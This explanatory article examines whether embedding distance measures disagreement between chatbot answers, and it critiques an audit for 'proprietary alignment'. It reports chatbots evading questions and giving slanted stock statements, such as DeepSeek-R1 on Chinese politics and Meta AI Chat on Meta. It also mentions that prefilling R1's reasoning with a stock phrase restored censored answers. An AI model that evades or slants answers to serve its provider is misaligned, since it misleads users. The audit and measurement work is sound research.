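# Can embedding distance measure disagreement between language model outputs?

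## What embedding distance is and what a valid measure of disagreement needs

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. Developers train such models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a program can compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Search, clustering and paraphrase detection all use this comparison. Researchers who study large language models also give several models the same prompt, compute an embedding of each answer, and treat the distance between the embeddings as a measure of how much the models disagree.

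Embedding distance is usually read as a measure of difference in semantic content, whatever the exact words. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), for example, relies on this reading to measure whether two models' messages grow more alike during a conversation. An auditor who accepts it can compare a hundred chatbots without anyone reading their answers. But semantic content includes much more than the position an answer takes, and how much of each ends up in the vector depends on how the embedding model works.

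### From an answer to a vector

The model that computes embeddings is the encoder. Hugging Face's *E5-large* page, which documents a widely used open encoder, gives the steps in code. A tokenizer cuts the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network of 24 layers then computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. The layers mix information between positions, so the vector for "go" changes when "not" stands next to it. Pooling reduces the many token vectors to one: E5-large takes their average, while other encoders keep only the vector of the last token or of a special marker at the start. Normalisation then divides the result by its own length. For an answer of $n$ tokens with final vectors $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_n$,

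$$\mathbf{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_t,\qquad \mathbf{e}=\frac{\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|}.$$

A whole answer therefore gets one vector, whatever its length, and that vector averages the sentence stating the verdict with all the others. E5-large also discards everything after the 512th token, so a conclusion that comes later than that doesn't affect the embedding.

To compare two embeddings, most researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

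$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance is twice the embedding distance, so both distances rank pairs of texts in the same order.

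What comes out close to what depends on training. Developers of similarity encoders mostly use contrastive training, in which they collect pairs of texts that belong together and adjust the network until each text lies nearer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}^{+})/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}_i)/\tau}},$$

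where $\mathbf{a}^{+}$ is the partner, the $\mathbf{b}_i$ are the other texts and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. E5-large has a temperature of 0.01. At that setting a lead of only 0.05 in cosine gives the partner about 150 times the weight of a competitor, so training has little reason to push unrelated texts far apart. Its cosines accordingly lie mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, and Hugging Face advises users to attend to the order of the scores and to ignore their absolute size.

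The training pairs determine which texts an encoder treats as similar. According to its Hugging Face page, *all-mpnet-base-v2* was trained on more than a billion pairs, including 726 million pairs of Reddit comments, 116 million pairs of abstracts from papers linked by citation and 77 million pairs of duplicate questions. None of these sources labels whether the paired texts agree. A paper may cite another to refute it, and a Reddit comment may contradict the one it is paired with, but these still count as matching pairs. Most of the other texts in a batch of 1,024 will be about something else, so the topic alone is usually enough to identify the matching text. Training therefore strongly rewards the encoder for recording what a text is about, but only weakly, if at all, for recording which side the text takes.

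Some encoders are anisotropic, meaning that their embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured this in nineteen encoders. Two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 under GPT-2, an older language model not trained for similarity. The average is 0.696 under E5-large, 0.308 under BGE-large and 0.016 under all-mpnet-base. A raw distance means little without this baseline, because a distance of 0.2 is about two thirds of the average distance between random sentences under E5-large but about a fifth under all-mpnet-base.

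Parupudi also tested when cosine is the wrong formula. In GPT-2, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance and dominates the cosine calculation. Across the nine encoders with this kind of concentration, measures based on ranks or absolute differences ordered sentence pairs better than cosine, by about 0.05 in Spearman correlation (a correlation between two orderings, with 1 for identical ones). Across the ten encoders whose variance is well spread, the best alternative improved on cosine by 0.001. E5-large belongs to this second group despite its high baseline, because no single direction dominates it. So for the fine-tuned encoders that people normally use for similarity, switching to another simple formula barely improves the ordering.

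Cosine can still be inaccurate. On pairs of Quora questions, cosine scores from the ten well-spread encoders had an average correlation of 0.593 with human labels of duplicates. The average correlation was 0.236 on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

The documentation for LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, contains a small example of the problem. Its *Embedding Distance* page reports a distance of about 0.097 between "I shall go" and "I shan't go", and 0.038 between "I shall go" and "I will go". The contradiction is correctly placed farther away than the paraphrase. But a distance of 0.097 is still a cosine similarity of 0.903, for two sentences that differ in one word and cannot both be true. In a three-hundred-word answer, the same reversal would have far more shared text around it.

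### Four kinds of disagreement

Two answers to one prompt can differ in several ways, and a measure may detect some of them and miss others. Suppose the question is whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. If one answer supports the charge and another opposes it, they differ in stance. Two supporting answers may still differ in content, because they give different figures or one leaves out the effect on poorer commuters. They may also report the same facts but differ in framing, as when one opens with cleaner air and treats the loss to shops as minor, while the other opens with that loss. A model may also decline to give a view, which is a difference in behaviour.

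These vary independently, but embedding distance combines them into one number. A refusal is probably the easiest to detect, since it tends to be short and to concern the model's own limits more than road pricing, though part of the distance will then come from its brevity because length also affects an embedding. Framing is likely to be among the hardest. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which compares models' answers in Chinese and English about trans-border communities, acknowledges that its distance measure can miss differences in framing, because answers can stay on the same topic and arrange the same facts into different interpretations. The study therefore scores framing with a written rubric and uses embeddings as a supplement.

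### Why evaluators want a measure without a judge

The common alternative is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. A judge can in principle assess stance and ignore style, which no distance formula does by itself, but it takes more computation. Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 100 embeddings and some arithmetic, or 4,950 calls to a judge that compares two answers at a time. Many encoders are also small (E5-large has 335 million parameters) and return the same vector for the same text, apart from negligible differences between software versions.

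Judges are less steady, since switching judges can change the measured misalignment rate even when the answers stay the same. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on 5,000 harmless exchanges about unpopular aesthetic tastes and generated 150 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The misalignment rate was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini, using identical answers and thresholds. In a second experiment, with a model fine-tuned on harmless but scatological material, the same switch raised the rate from 3.15% to 5.18%.

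The decision rule mattered even more than the judge. When Gupta and colleagues also counted answers that scored exactly 30, GPT-4o mini's rate in the first experiment rose from 3.72% to 9.62%. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, the rate was 5.88% under either rule. Averaging therefore removes part of the instability, but the rates still depend on the choice of judge, and Gupta and colleagues recommend treating them as relative figures.

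Some researchers therefore use embeddings to check a judge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to restore good behaviour after an instruction to be dishonest or dismissive. By the judge's scores, certain middle layers of the network were the best place to intervene. Similarity between the steered answers and those of a well-behaved baseline peaked at the same layers, around 23 to 26 for dishonesty and 29 for dismissiveness. However, the researchers had to choose a similarity formula for each trait, matching sentence by sentence for dishonesty and comparing whole answers for dismissiveness. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) replaced its judge with cosine similarity and found the same ranking of methods. The score compared a model's output with the correct topic,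 and contrastive training teaches an encoder to record topic. Both checks are favourable cases for embeddings because they have a fixed reference text to measure against.

The encoder has to be chosen, much as a judge does, and the choice changes the distances. LangChain's page repeats its example with a second encoder, and the distance between "I shall go" and "I shan't go" rises from 0.097 to 0.549, while the distance for the paraphrase rises from 0.038 to 0.210. Under both encoders the contradiction is about 2.6 times as far away as the paraphrase. But the second encoder gives the paraphrase a larger distance than the first gives the contradiction, so no single threshold for "these answers disagree" would work for both. In a footnote, LangChain describes the measure as less reliable than evaluators that use a language model directly.

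### What validity means for a distance

Embedding distance can be repeatable without measuring disagreement. Whether it measures disagreement is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks the concept it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. They cannot observe either directly, so they have to argue from how a test behaves.

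A valid measure of disagreement needs convergent validity, which means that it agrees with other measures of disagreement. If experts rate how strongly two answers oppose each other, the embedding distance should rise with their ratings. The measure also needs discriminant validity, which means that it doesn't respond to things other than disagreement. If someone rewrites an answer in a chattier style but keeps its position, the distance between the two versions should be close to zero.

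A measure can pass one test and fail the other. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) carefully tests convergent validity. The study divided discussions among models into 1,500 stretches of ten rounds, computed the distance between every pair of stretches, and sorted the pairs into five equal groups by distance. Two language models then rated pairs for similarity without seeing the distances, and their ratings of overall meaning closely matched the distances. This supports embedding distance as a measure of overall similarity in meaning, which is what the study needed. It doesn't establish whether embedding distance can separate two texts on the same subject that reach opposite conclusions, because such texts share much of their meaning.

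### The Proxy Presumption

The fullest criticism of the usual reading comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*. Their title is a name for the habit of taking a convenient geometric quantity, most often cosine similarity, and calling it novelty, creativity or bias without testing whether it is. They model a document as the product of a concept $c$, the thing a researcher wants to measure, and nuisance attributes $\mathbf{z}$ such as topic, length and authorship. For a comparison of two documents they then grant the encoder more than any real one achieves. They suppose that it keeps the two apart, so that each embedding consists of a concept part followed by a nuisance part, $\mathbf{e}=[\mathbf{c}\oplus\mathbf{z}]$. With a prime for the second document, cosine similarity over the full vectors becomes

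$$\cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}')=\frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}'+\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}'}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}'\|},$$

where the squared length of each embedding is the sum of the squared lengths of its two parts. The squared Euclidean distance $d^2$ splits into the squared distance between the concept parts and the squared distance between the nuisance parts:

$$d^2=d_{\text{concept}}^2+d_{\text{nuisance}}^2.$$

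Both formulas add the two parts. When the nuisance part is much longer than the concept part, a high cosine mostly indicates a shared topic. A large distance may come from either part, and we can't tell which from the total.

A small calculation shows how badly embedding distance can measure disagreement. In this example, the concept is stance, which we assume accounts for 10% of the squared length of a unit vector, and nuisance accounts for the other 90%. We compare an answer with two others, an opponent and an ally. The opponent takes the opposite stance in the same style and vocabulary, so its stance part points the other way and its nuisance part is identical. The ally takes the same stance in other words, with a cosine of 0.70 between the nuisance parts.

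| Compared answer | Stance contributes | Nuisance contributes | Cosine | Embedding distance | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Ally | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The opponent looks closer on every measure. If stance has a share $s$ of the squared length and the ally's nuisance cosine is $r$, the opponent has cosine $1-2s$ and the ally $s+(1-s)r$, so the order goes wrong whenever

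$$r<\frac{1-3s}{1-s}.$$

When stance accounts for 10% of the squared length, the limit is about 0.78, and at 20% it is 0.50. The limit falls to zero only when stance reaches a third of the squared length, at which point an ally with entirely unrelated wording ties with the opponent.

By the same arithmetic, if opponent and ally resemble the original equally in their nuisance parts, the ally's similarity to the original is higher by $2s$, or 0.20 here, whatever the value of $r$. A weak stance signal is therefore enough to rank them correctly when the evaluator keeps everything else constant. Answers from different chatbots don't meet this condition, because each model has habits of length, layout and vocabulary that recur across prompts.

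Li and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which they call metric indeterminacy. Even if the concept were perfectly isolated, cosine or Euclidean distance might not be the right way to measure differences in it. This seems to be the smaller problem in practice. Parupudi found almost no difference among distance formulas on encoders whose embeddings are well spread out. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which used embeddings to rank text generators, found that four quite different distances gave nearly the same ranking under any one encoder, but changing the encoder shifted the ranks. A new formula applied to the full vectors would still include all the nuisance variation in them.

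### Does the impossibility proof reach these encoders?

Li and colleagues make a formal claim of non-identification, meaning that the data are not enough to determine which part of the representation is the concept. They stack concept and nuisance into one hidden vector $\mathbf{h}=[c;\mathbf{z}]$ and assume that its components are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. A rotation $R$ leaves this distribution unchanged. For any generator $G$ that turns hidden vectors into documents, a second generator $G'(\mathbf{x})=G(R^{\top}\mathbf{x})$ produces from $R\mathbf{h}$ exactly the documents that $G$ produces from $\mathbf{h}$. Since $R\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ have the same distribution, a learning method that fits only the distribution of documents provides no basis for choosing between the two generators. The coordinate that a researcher takes for the concept may therefore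 be a blend of concept and nuisance.

The argument comes from a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which states that no method can separate the hidden factors of arbitrary data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The paper adds that real data may have structure a method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) limits the theorem to learning from unlabelled observations alone and treats it as a reason to add explicit or implicit supervision.

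Encoders such as E5-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 fall outside those conditions. They are trained on pairs, which carry information about what belongs together that separate documents lack. Their contrastive loss is not a likelihood of documents, and it works on vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere and so cannot be Gaussian. For this setting, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that an encoder which minimises the contrastive loss recovers the true hidden factors up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the factors are spread uniformly over a sphere and that, within each pair, the second item's factors follow a bell-shaped distribution around the first's, equally in all directions.

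Rotation, moreover, does no harm to a distance. The cosine between $R\mathbf{a}$ and $R\mathbf{b}$ equals the cosine between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, because turning both vectors leaves the angle between them alone. The proposition threatens a researcher who reads one coordinate as "the stance axis". It does not touch one who compares whole vectors, unless the ambiguity goes beyond rotation, as it can for a model fitted to unlabelled text. (A map that turns each point by an angle depending on its distance from the origin also preserves the Gaussian, and that map does change cosines.)

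None of this makes embedding distance a valid measure of disagreement. Under the positive theorem, the embedding recovers all the hidden factors, including topic and style, and the cosine over all of them is the same sum in which the opponent scored higher. The theorem also assumes that the factors vary equally within pairs, which fits text poorly, because two papers linked by citation share a subject far more reliably than a conclusion. *InfoNCE* (2024) extends the result to unequal variation by weighting each factor according to how much it varies within pairs, and proves that factors with different weights end up in separate blocks. In principle, stance could then be separated from topic. But the proof is for a modified loss that estimates the weights, while E5-large uses the ordinary one, and a researcher would still have to find the stance block and apply the distance to that block alone.

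For these encoders, the paper's two formulas make a stronger case than its impossibility proof. They need no theorem about learning, only a vector that contains both stance and other information. How much of a given encoder's vector reflects stance, and how much the nuisance varies in a given set of answers, are empirical questions.

### A protocol for finding out

Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts, and coded the evidence in each. Eleven reported a proper check of reliability. One fully established convergent validity. None fully established discriminant validity, though eleven had partial evidence for it. These counts need caution because several of the papers present human-labelled datasets of emotion or hate speech and don't use a distance measure, and because Li and colleagues leave a repeat of the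 coding by independent raters to later work. Still, discriminant validity had the least evidence, and it is the property that the opponent-and-ally calculation puts in doubt.

Their remedy, the Construct Validity Protocol, has three phases. A researcher first defines the concept, lists the nuisances, and collects example texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. The second phase designs the instrument so as to keep nuisance out. This can happen in the text, by extracting relevant passages, evening out style or masking names; in the representation, by removing directions that predict topic or author; or in the score. For the last, Li and colleagues propose counterfactual neutralization, in which a language model rewrites the text to take out the concept and keep the rest, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score:

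$$\hat{C}=f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{obs}})-f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{base}}).$$

In theory, the idea suits stance well, but it brings a language model back into the measurement. The model's prompt and version may affect the result, so an evaluator who wanted to avoid judges only partly does so.

In the third phase, the researcher reports a set of "Validity Cards". For the stability card, the researcher changes the encoder or the pooling and checks whether the scores agree in absolute value. The scores from LangChain's two encoders do not. For another card, the researcher compares the score with independent expert ratings and reports how reliable those ratings are. Li and colleagues consider a third card the most diagnostic. For this one, the researcher tries to predict the score from length, style and topic alone, then tests whether the score improves the prediction of a human label beyond what those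 three features achieve. Two further cards, on known groups and outside outcomes, complement these.

Li and colleagues tried the stability and nuisance cards on GoEmotions, a collection of short comments with human labels for emotion. The concept was gratitude, and the score was a probability computed from sentence embeddings. Eight variants of the pipeline agreed well, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of absolute agreement) of 0.85 for single variants. Length and style explained 2% of the variation in the score. Topic explained 78%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the score failed. The topic variables came from word counts, and people express gratitude largely by writing "thanks", so these variables must have contained much of the concept. Adding the score still raised the area under the ROC curve (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) from 0.966 to 0.983.

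This problem is worse for disagreement, because people who take different sides often choose different words, so a regression that removes the effect of vocabulary also removes some of the effect of stance. Researchers can avoid this by constructing two variants of an answer, one that reverses its position but keeps its wording as far as grammar allows, and one that rewords it but keeps its position. A valid distance must be larger between the original and the reversed answer than between the original and the reworded one.

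## Auditing chatbots for answers that differ from their peers'

An auditor comparing deployed chatbots cannot vary only the position an answer takes and hold everything else constant, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use control questions in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They look for proprietary alignment, their term for behaviour that a provider builds into a chatbot to serve the provider's own aims, such as evasiveness about the provider itself. Contested questions have no agreed neutral answer, so they measure how far each chatbot's answers are from those of other chatbots. They count any systematic departure from the other models as disagreement, but the departures they are interested in are refusal, evasion and slanted framing.

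### The deviation score

Suppose that $K$ models answer the same $N$ questions, and that $\mathbf{e}_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of model $j$'s answer to question $i$. For each answer, the auditor computes the embedding distance to every other model's answer to that question and takes the mean:

$$\delta_i^{(j)}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(1-\cos\left(\mathbf{e}_i^{(j)},\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}\right)\right).$$

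The deviation score of model $j$ is the average of these means over all the questions:

$$D_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^{(j)}.$$

With eight models, each answer is compared with the answers from the other seven. A model that consistently answers differently from the others gets a high score, whatever the reason for the difference. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that the absolute size of a score has no meaning by itself, so they compare the model under audit (the target) with the remaining models (the baseline).

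For this they use a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups vary equally. If $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the mean per-question scores of target and baseline, $s_T$ and $s_B$ the standard deviations and $n_T$ and $n_B$ the numbers of observations, then

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_T-\bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

A large $t$ gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the target's true average were no higher than the baseline's. If the p-value is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the target deviates. The baseline models' scores exclude their distances to the target, because a very unusual target would otherwise raise the baseline average it has to exceed.

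### What the audit found

The eight models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta AI Chat (Meta's chatbot, built on Llama 4) and two deployments of DeepSeek-R1, one from its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and one from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. GPT-4o listed sensitive topics, then wrote several questions on each. Each model answered 100 questions about China, 100 about the United States and 50 about Meta, for a total of 2,000 answers. The US questions served as a control, since a chatbot that is unusual in general should deviate on these too.

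The main encoder was INSTRUCTOR, which takes a written instruction along with the text. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025), an earlier version of the audit, gives the example "Represent the input sentence for detecting political censorship or avoidance". The targets' scores in the three main comparisons are identical in both versions, so the answers probably date from spring 2025. The baseline scores differ because the earlier version still counted the baseline models' distances to the target. The 2026 version adds three general-purpose encoders. Each cell below gives the target's score and then the baseline's.

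| Encoder | DeepSeek-R1, China questions | DeepSeek-R1, US questions | Meta AI Chat, Meta questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTOR | 0.0561 / 0.0227 | 0.0296 / 0.0278 | 0.0520 / 0.0272 |
| BGE-large | 0.1950 / 0.0900 | 0.1142 / 0.1126 | 0.2358 / 0.1101 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.2007 / 0.0920 | 0.1112 / 0.1152 | 0.3350 / 0.1333 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.2892 / 0.1513 | 0.1747 / 0.1736 | 0.3498 / 0.1822 |

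On the China questions, DeepSeek's own deployment of R1 scored about twice the baseline or more under every encoder, with p-values between $2.4\times10^{-28}$ and $5.9\times10^{-12}$. On the US questions, it did not differ significantly from the baseline under any encoder. Meta AI Chat also scored roughly twice the baseline on questions about Meta. Both deviations appeared even with the three general encoders, which were given no instruction about censorship, so the answers must have differed in ways detectable with an ordinary similarity encoder.

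The AWS copy of R1 did not stand out on the China questions, scoring 0.0286 under INSTRUCTOR, about the same as Claude's 0.0285. Llama 4 Maverick likewise showed no significant deviation on the Meta questions. Comparisons between deployments of the same base model are the most persuasive part of the audit, because such deployments probably also have much of their style in common. R1 and its AWS copy differ on the China questions but not on the US questions, so the cause is probably how DeepSeek or Amazon set up its deployment.

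Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested whether the score rises when they add the behaviour deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on four mixtures of answers to sensitive questions. The share of answers from DeepSeek's deployment of R1 was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the rest came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The deviation score rose with the share of R1 answers over 12 passes through the training data, and a difference appeared after a single pass.

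This shows that the score responds to a growing amount of R1-like text, but not which property of that text is responsible, because fine-tuning on R1's answers teaches the small model their length, phrasing and layout as well as their evasiveness. A better control would have included a fifth mixture, with answers as short and uniform as R1's but fully informative. If the score had stayed low for that mixture, there would be much stronger evidence that evasiveness was the cause.

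### Two false positives on the control questions

Arbabi and Kerschbaum then repeated the test with each of the eight models in turn as the target and the other seven as the baseline. Their table of full results for INSTRUCTOR gives every model's deviation score.

| Model | China questions | US questions | Meta questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, own deployment | 0.0561 (significant) | 0.0296 | 0.0340 |
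| Meta AI Chat | 0.0287 | 0.0330 (significant) | 0.0520 (significant) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0285 | 0.0327 (significant) | 0.0318 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on AWS | 0.0286 | 0.0274 | 0.0298 |
| Command R+ | 0.0276 | 0.0259 | 0.0302 |
| Mistral Large | 0.0269 | 0.0273 | 0.0310 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0259 | 0.0253 | 0.0303 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 0.0259 | 0.0248 | 0.0282 |
| Average of all eight | 0.0310 | 0.0283 | 0.0334 |

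Only the suspected model's score was significant on the China and Meta questions, but two other models had significant scores on the US questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.0327 against a baseline of 0.0268 ($p\approx3.5\times10^{-8}$), and Meta AI Chat scored 0.0330 against 0.0267 ($p\approx2.1\times10^{-4}$). Arbabi and Kerschbaum had no reason to expect proprietary alignment from any model on the US questions, which served as a control, and they attribute both results to differences of style or topic. Two of the eight models were therefore significant in the control, where a threshold of 0.05 should produce about one false positive in twenty tests.

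The arithmetic of the score makes such results likely. Each distance between two models counts towards both of their scores. If $B_j$ is the baseline average without model $j$, and $\bar{D}$ is the average score of all $K$ models, it follows that

$$D_j-B_j=\frac{K}{K-2}\left(D_j-\bar{D}\right).$$

For eight models the factor is 4/3. A target therefore exceeds its baseline exactly when it scores above the average of the whole pool, and at least one model does unless all the scores are equal. The t-test then only checks whether the excess is consistent across questions. Chatbots have consistent habits, so with 100 questions even a small excess can be highly significant. Claude's excess was 0.0059, less than a fifth of R1's 0.0334 on the China questions.

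An auditor could require a minimum size of difference as well as a small p-value. *Relative Bias* did this, but the 2026 version dropped the requirement. It set a margin of 2.81 times the standard deviation of the baseline models' average scores and treated smaller differences as unimportant. Calculated from the published scores, the margin on the US questions is about 0.008 for both Claude and Meta AI Chat. Their differences, computed as in *Relative Bias*, are about 0.005, so neither would have been flagged if differences had to exceed the margin. The two main findings would have remained, with differences of 0.0287 for R1 (margin 0.0035) and 0.0212 for Meta AI Chat (margin 0.0051).

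The false positive for Meta AI Chat also slightly weakens one of the main findings. Arbabi and Kerschbaum argue that a general peculiarity of a model would persist across subjects, whereas proprietary alignment appears only in its own domain. R1 fits this pattern well, but Meta AI Chat fits it less well because it exceeded its baseline by 0.0063 on the US questions and by 0.0248 on the Meta questions. If a general peculiarity contributes equally to both, it accounts for about a quarter of the deviation on the Meta questions. Anyone interpreting that deviation should first subtract the US result, which leaves 0.0185, still a large amount.

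### What the two judges add

The audit's second instrument is a pair of LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, neither of which was among the audited models. Each judge rated every answer on scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. On the 10-point scale, 1 means a neutral and factual answer, 7 means one that reframes the issue to fit an official narrative, and 9 and 10 mean refusal or full censorship. Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat the ratings as ranked but not evenly spaced, so they use medians. For each question, they subtract the other models' median rating from the target model's rating, then take the median of these differences across all questions. To test the result, they randomly resample the questions 20,000 times and recompute it each time.

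On the 10-point scale, R1's median on the China questions was 6 points above the baseline's according to GPT-5.2 and 7 points above according to Gemini. For Meta AI Chat on the Meta questions, the differences were 2.75 and 2.5 points. On the US questions, neither judge found a significant deviation for any model, including the two that embedding distance had flagged. Arbabi and Kerschbaum conclude that embedding distance is a sensitive screen but not a specific one, so the judge has to confirm that a high score reflects the relevant kind of difference.

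That is a reasonable division of labour and a fairly modest claim for the distance. But the judges' evidence that the two US results were false is less conclusive than it looks, because a median does not reflect anything that happens on fewer than half of the questions. A chatbot that evaded 40 of the 100 US questions and answered the other 60 like its peers could still have a median difference of zero. Claude may well have differed from the others only in style, but the judges' medians cannot show this. The share of answers with a high rating would have been more informative.

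The audit includes no human ratings of the answers, so the judges are the only independent check on the distance. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured how well the judges agreed with each other using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. On the 10-point scale, kappa was 0.845 for the China questions and 0.838 for the Meta questions, but 0.489 for the US questions. Two judges easily agree when one chatbot refuses or recites an official position, but they agree much less about which answers lean slightly when all of them are fairly balanced. These slight differences are the ones an auditor would most need a person to check.

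### Refusals, stock statements and length

Embedding distance agrees with the judges' ratings of R1 on China questions, but this could be because the same conspicuous answers raise both. A refusal differs from a substantive answer in almost every feature that an encoder captures, and the judges' rubric puts refusals at the top of the scale. The audit doesn't report how many answers were refusals or how long the answers were.

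Refusals were common on DeepSeek's models at the time. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. DeepSeek's model, prompted in 2025, refused about 36% of the questions in Chinese, while models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the refusals may come from software around the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded the traffic between a browser and DeepSeek's chat page in March 2025, when the page ran another of the company's models, V3. Filters outside the model blocked 28 of 80 English questions at least once in five attempts, sometimes after most of an answer had arrived. Users then saw a notice that the topic was out of scope.

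The published statistics allow a rough check on whether refusals at that rate could explain R1's score. Suppose that a share $f$ of its answers lies unusually far from the other models' answers, while the rest have the same average distance as the baseline. To raise the overall average by $\Delta$, the unusual answers must lie $\Delta/f$ above the baseline. This division alone gives the per-question scores a standard deviation of at least

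$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

For R1, $\Delta$ is 0.0334. If 36% of answers were affected, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.045. But the reported $t$ of 14.87 implies a standard error of about 0.0022, so the standard deviation over 100 questions is no more than about 0.022. That requires the fraction of affected answers, $f$, to be at least 0.69. On these assumptions, R1 answered more than two thirds of the China questions differently from its peers, so refusals on a minority of questions cannot fully explain the result. The judges' medians support this conclusion, since they require a large deviation on at least half of the questions.

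Stock statements could affect many of a chatbot's answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a template-like statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, and refused outright in only 2.7%. An audit ought to detect these statements because they are politically slanted. But they also resemble one another in wording, length and tone, so an encoder could separate them from ordinary answers without capturing their political position.

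According to Naseh and colleagues, R1 censors its answers even outside DeepSeek's website. When they wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. The copy on AWS should therefore have deviated too, but it did not. The host's settings may be responsible. Naseh and colleagues could restore full answers to 97.86% of the censored prompts by starting the model's reasoning with a stock phrase, so a host that always makes R1 reason first might unintentionally remove most of the censorship. This is only a guess, but the possibility is a reason why auditors should record the exact deployment and settings along with the model's name.

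The comparison still doesn't control for answer length. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average than the others, even after they removed refusals, and length affects an embedding independently of content. The US questions rule out the possibility that R1 is always brief, but not that it is brief only on Chinese politics. An auditor might count such brevity as evasive, often rightly, but the score would then show that R1 said less, not that it said something different.

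Counting refusals separately is a partial remedy. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compares 30 models on over a million prompts about social bias, and records cases where one model abstains and another answers as a separate measure from cosine distance. An auditor of R1 could do the same, then remove refusals and stock statements and recompute the distances among answers of similar length. If R1 still stood out, its remaining answers would have to differ in content, framing or style, which is closer to what the audit set out to find.

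### How the choice of baseline decides the result

The score measures a model's distance from the majority, so it depends on which models make up the majority. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their baseline consists mostly of Western models and that Eastern ones might lead to different results. Pan and Xu give a reason to expect this, since the other Chinese models in their study also refused many of the questions in Chinese, from 10% for ChatGLM to about 60% for BaiChuan.

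To illustrate the effect with a simplified pool, suppose there are eight models, and each gives either stock statements or ordinary answers to the China questions. Suppose also that two models of the same kind are 0.0227 apart, the baseline average in the audit, and two models of different kinds are 0.0561 apart, R1's average distance from the others.

| Models giving stock statements | Their score | Score of the models that answer | Which models exceed their baseline |
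|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0561 | 0.0275 | The one with stock statements |
| 2 | 0.0513 | 0.0322 | The two with stock statements |
| 4 | 0.0418 | 0.0418 | None |
| 7 | 0.0275 | 0.0561 | The one that answers |

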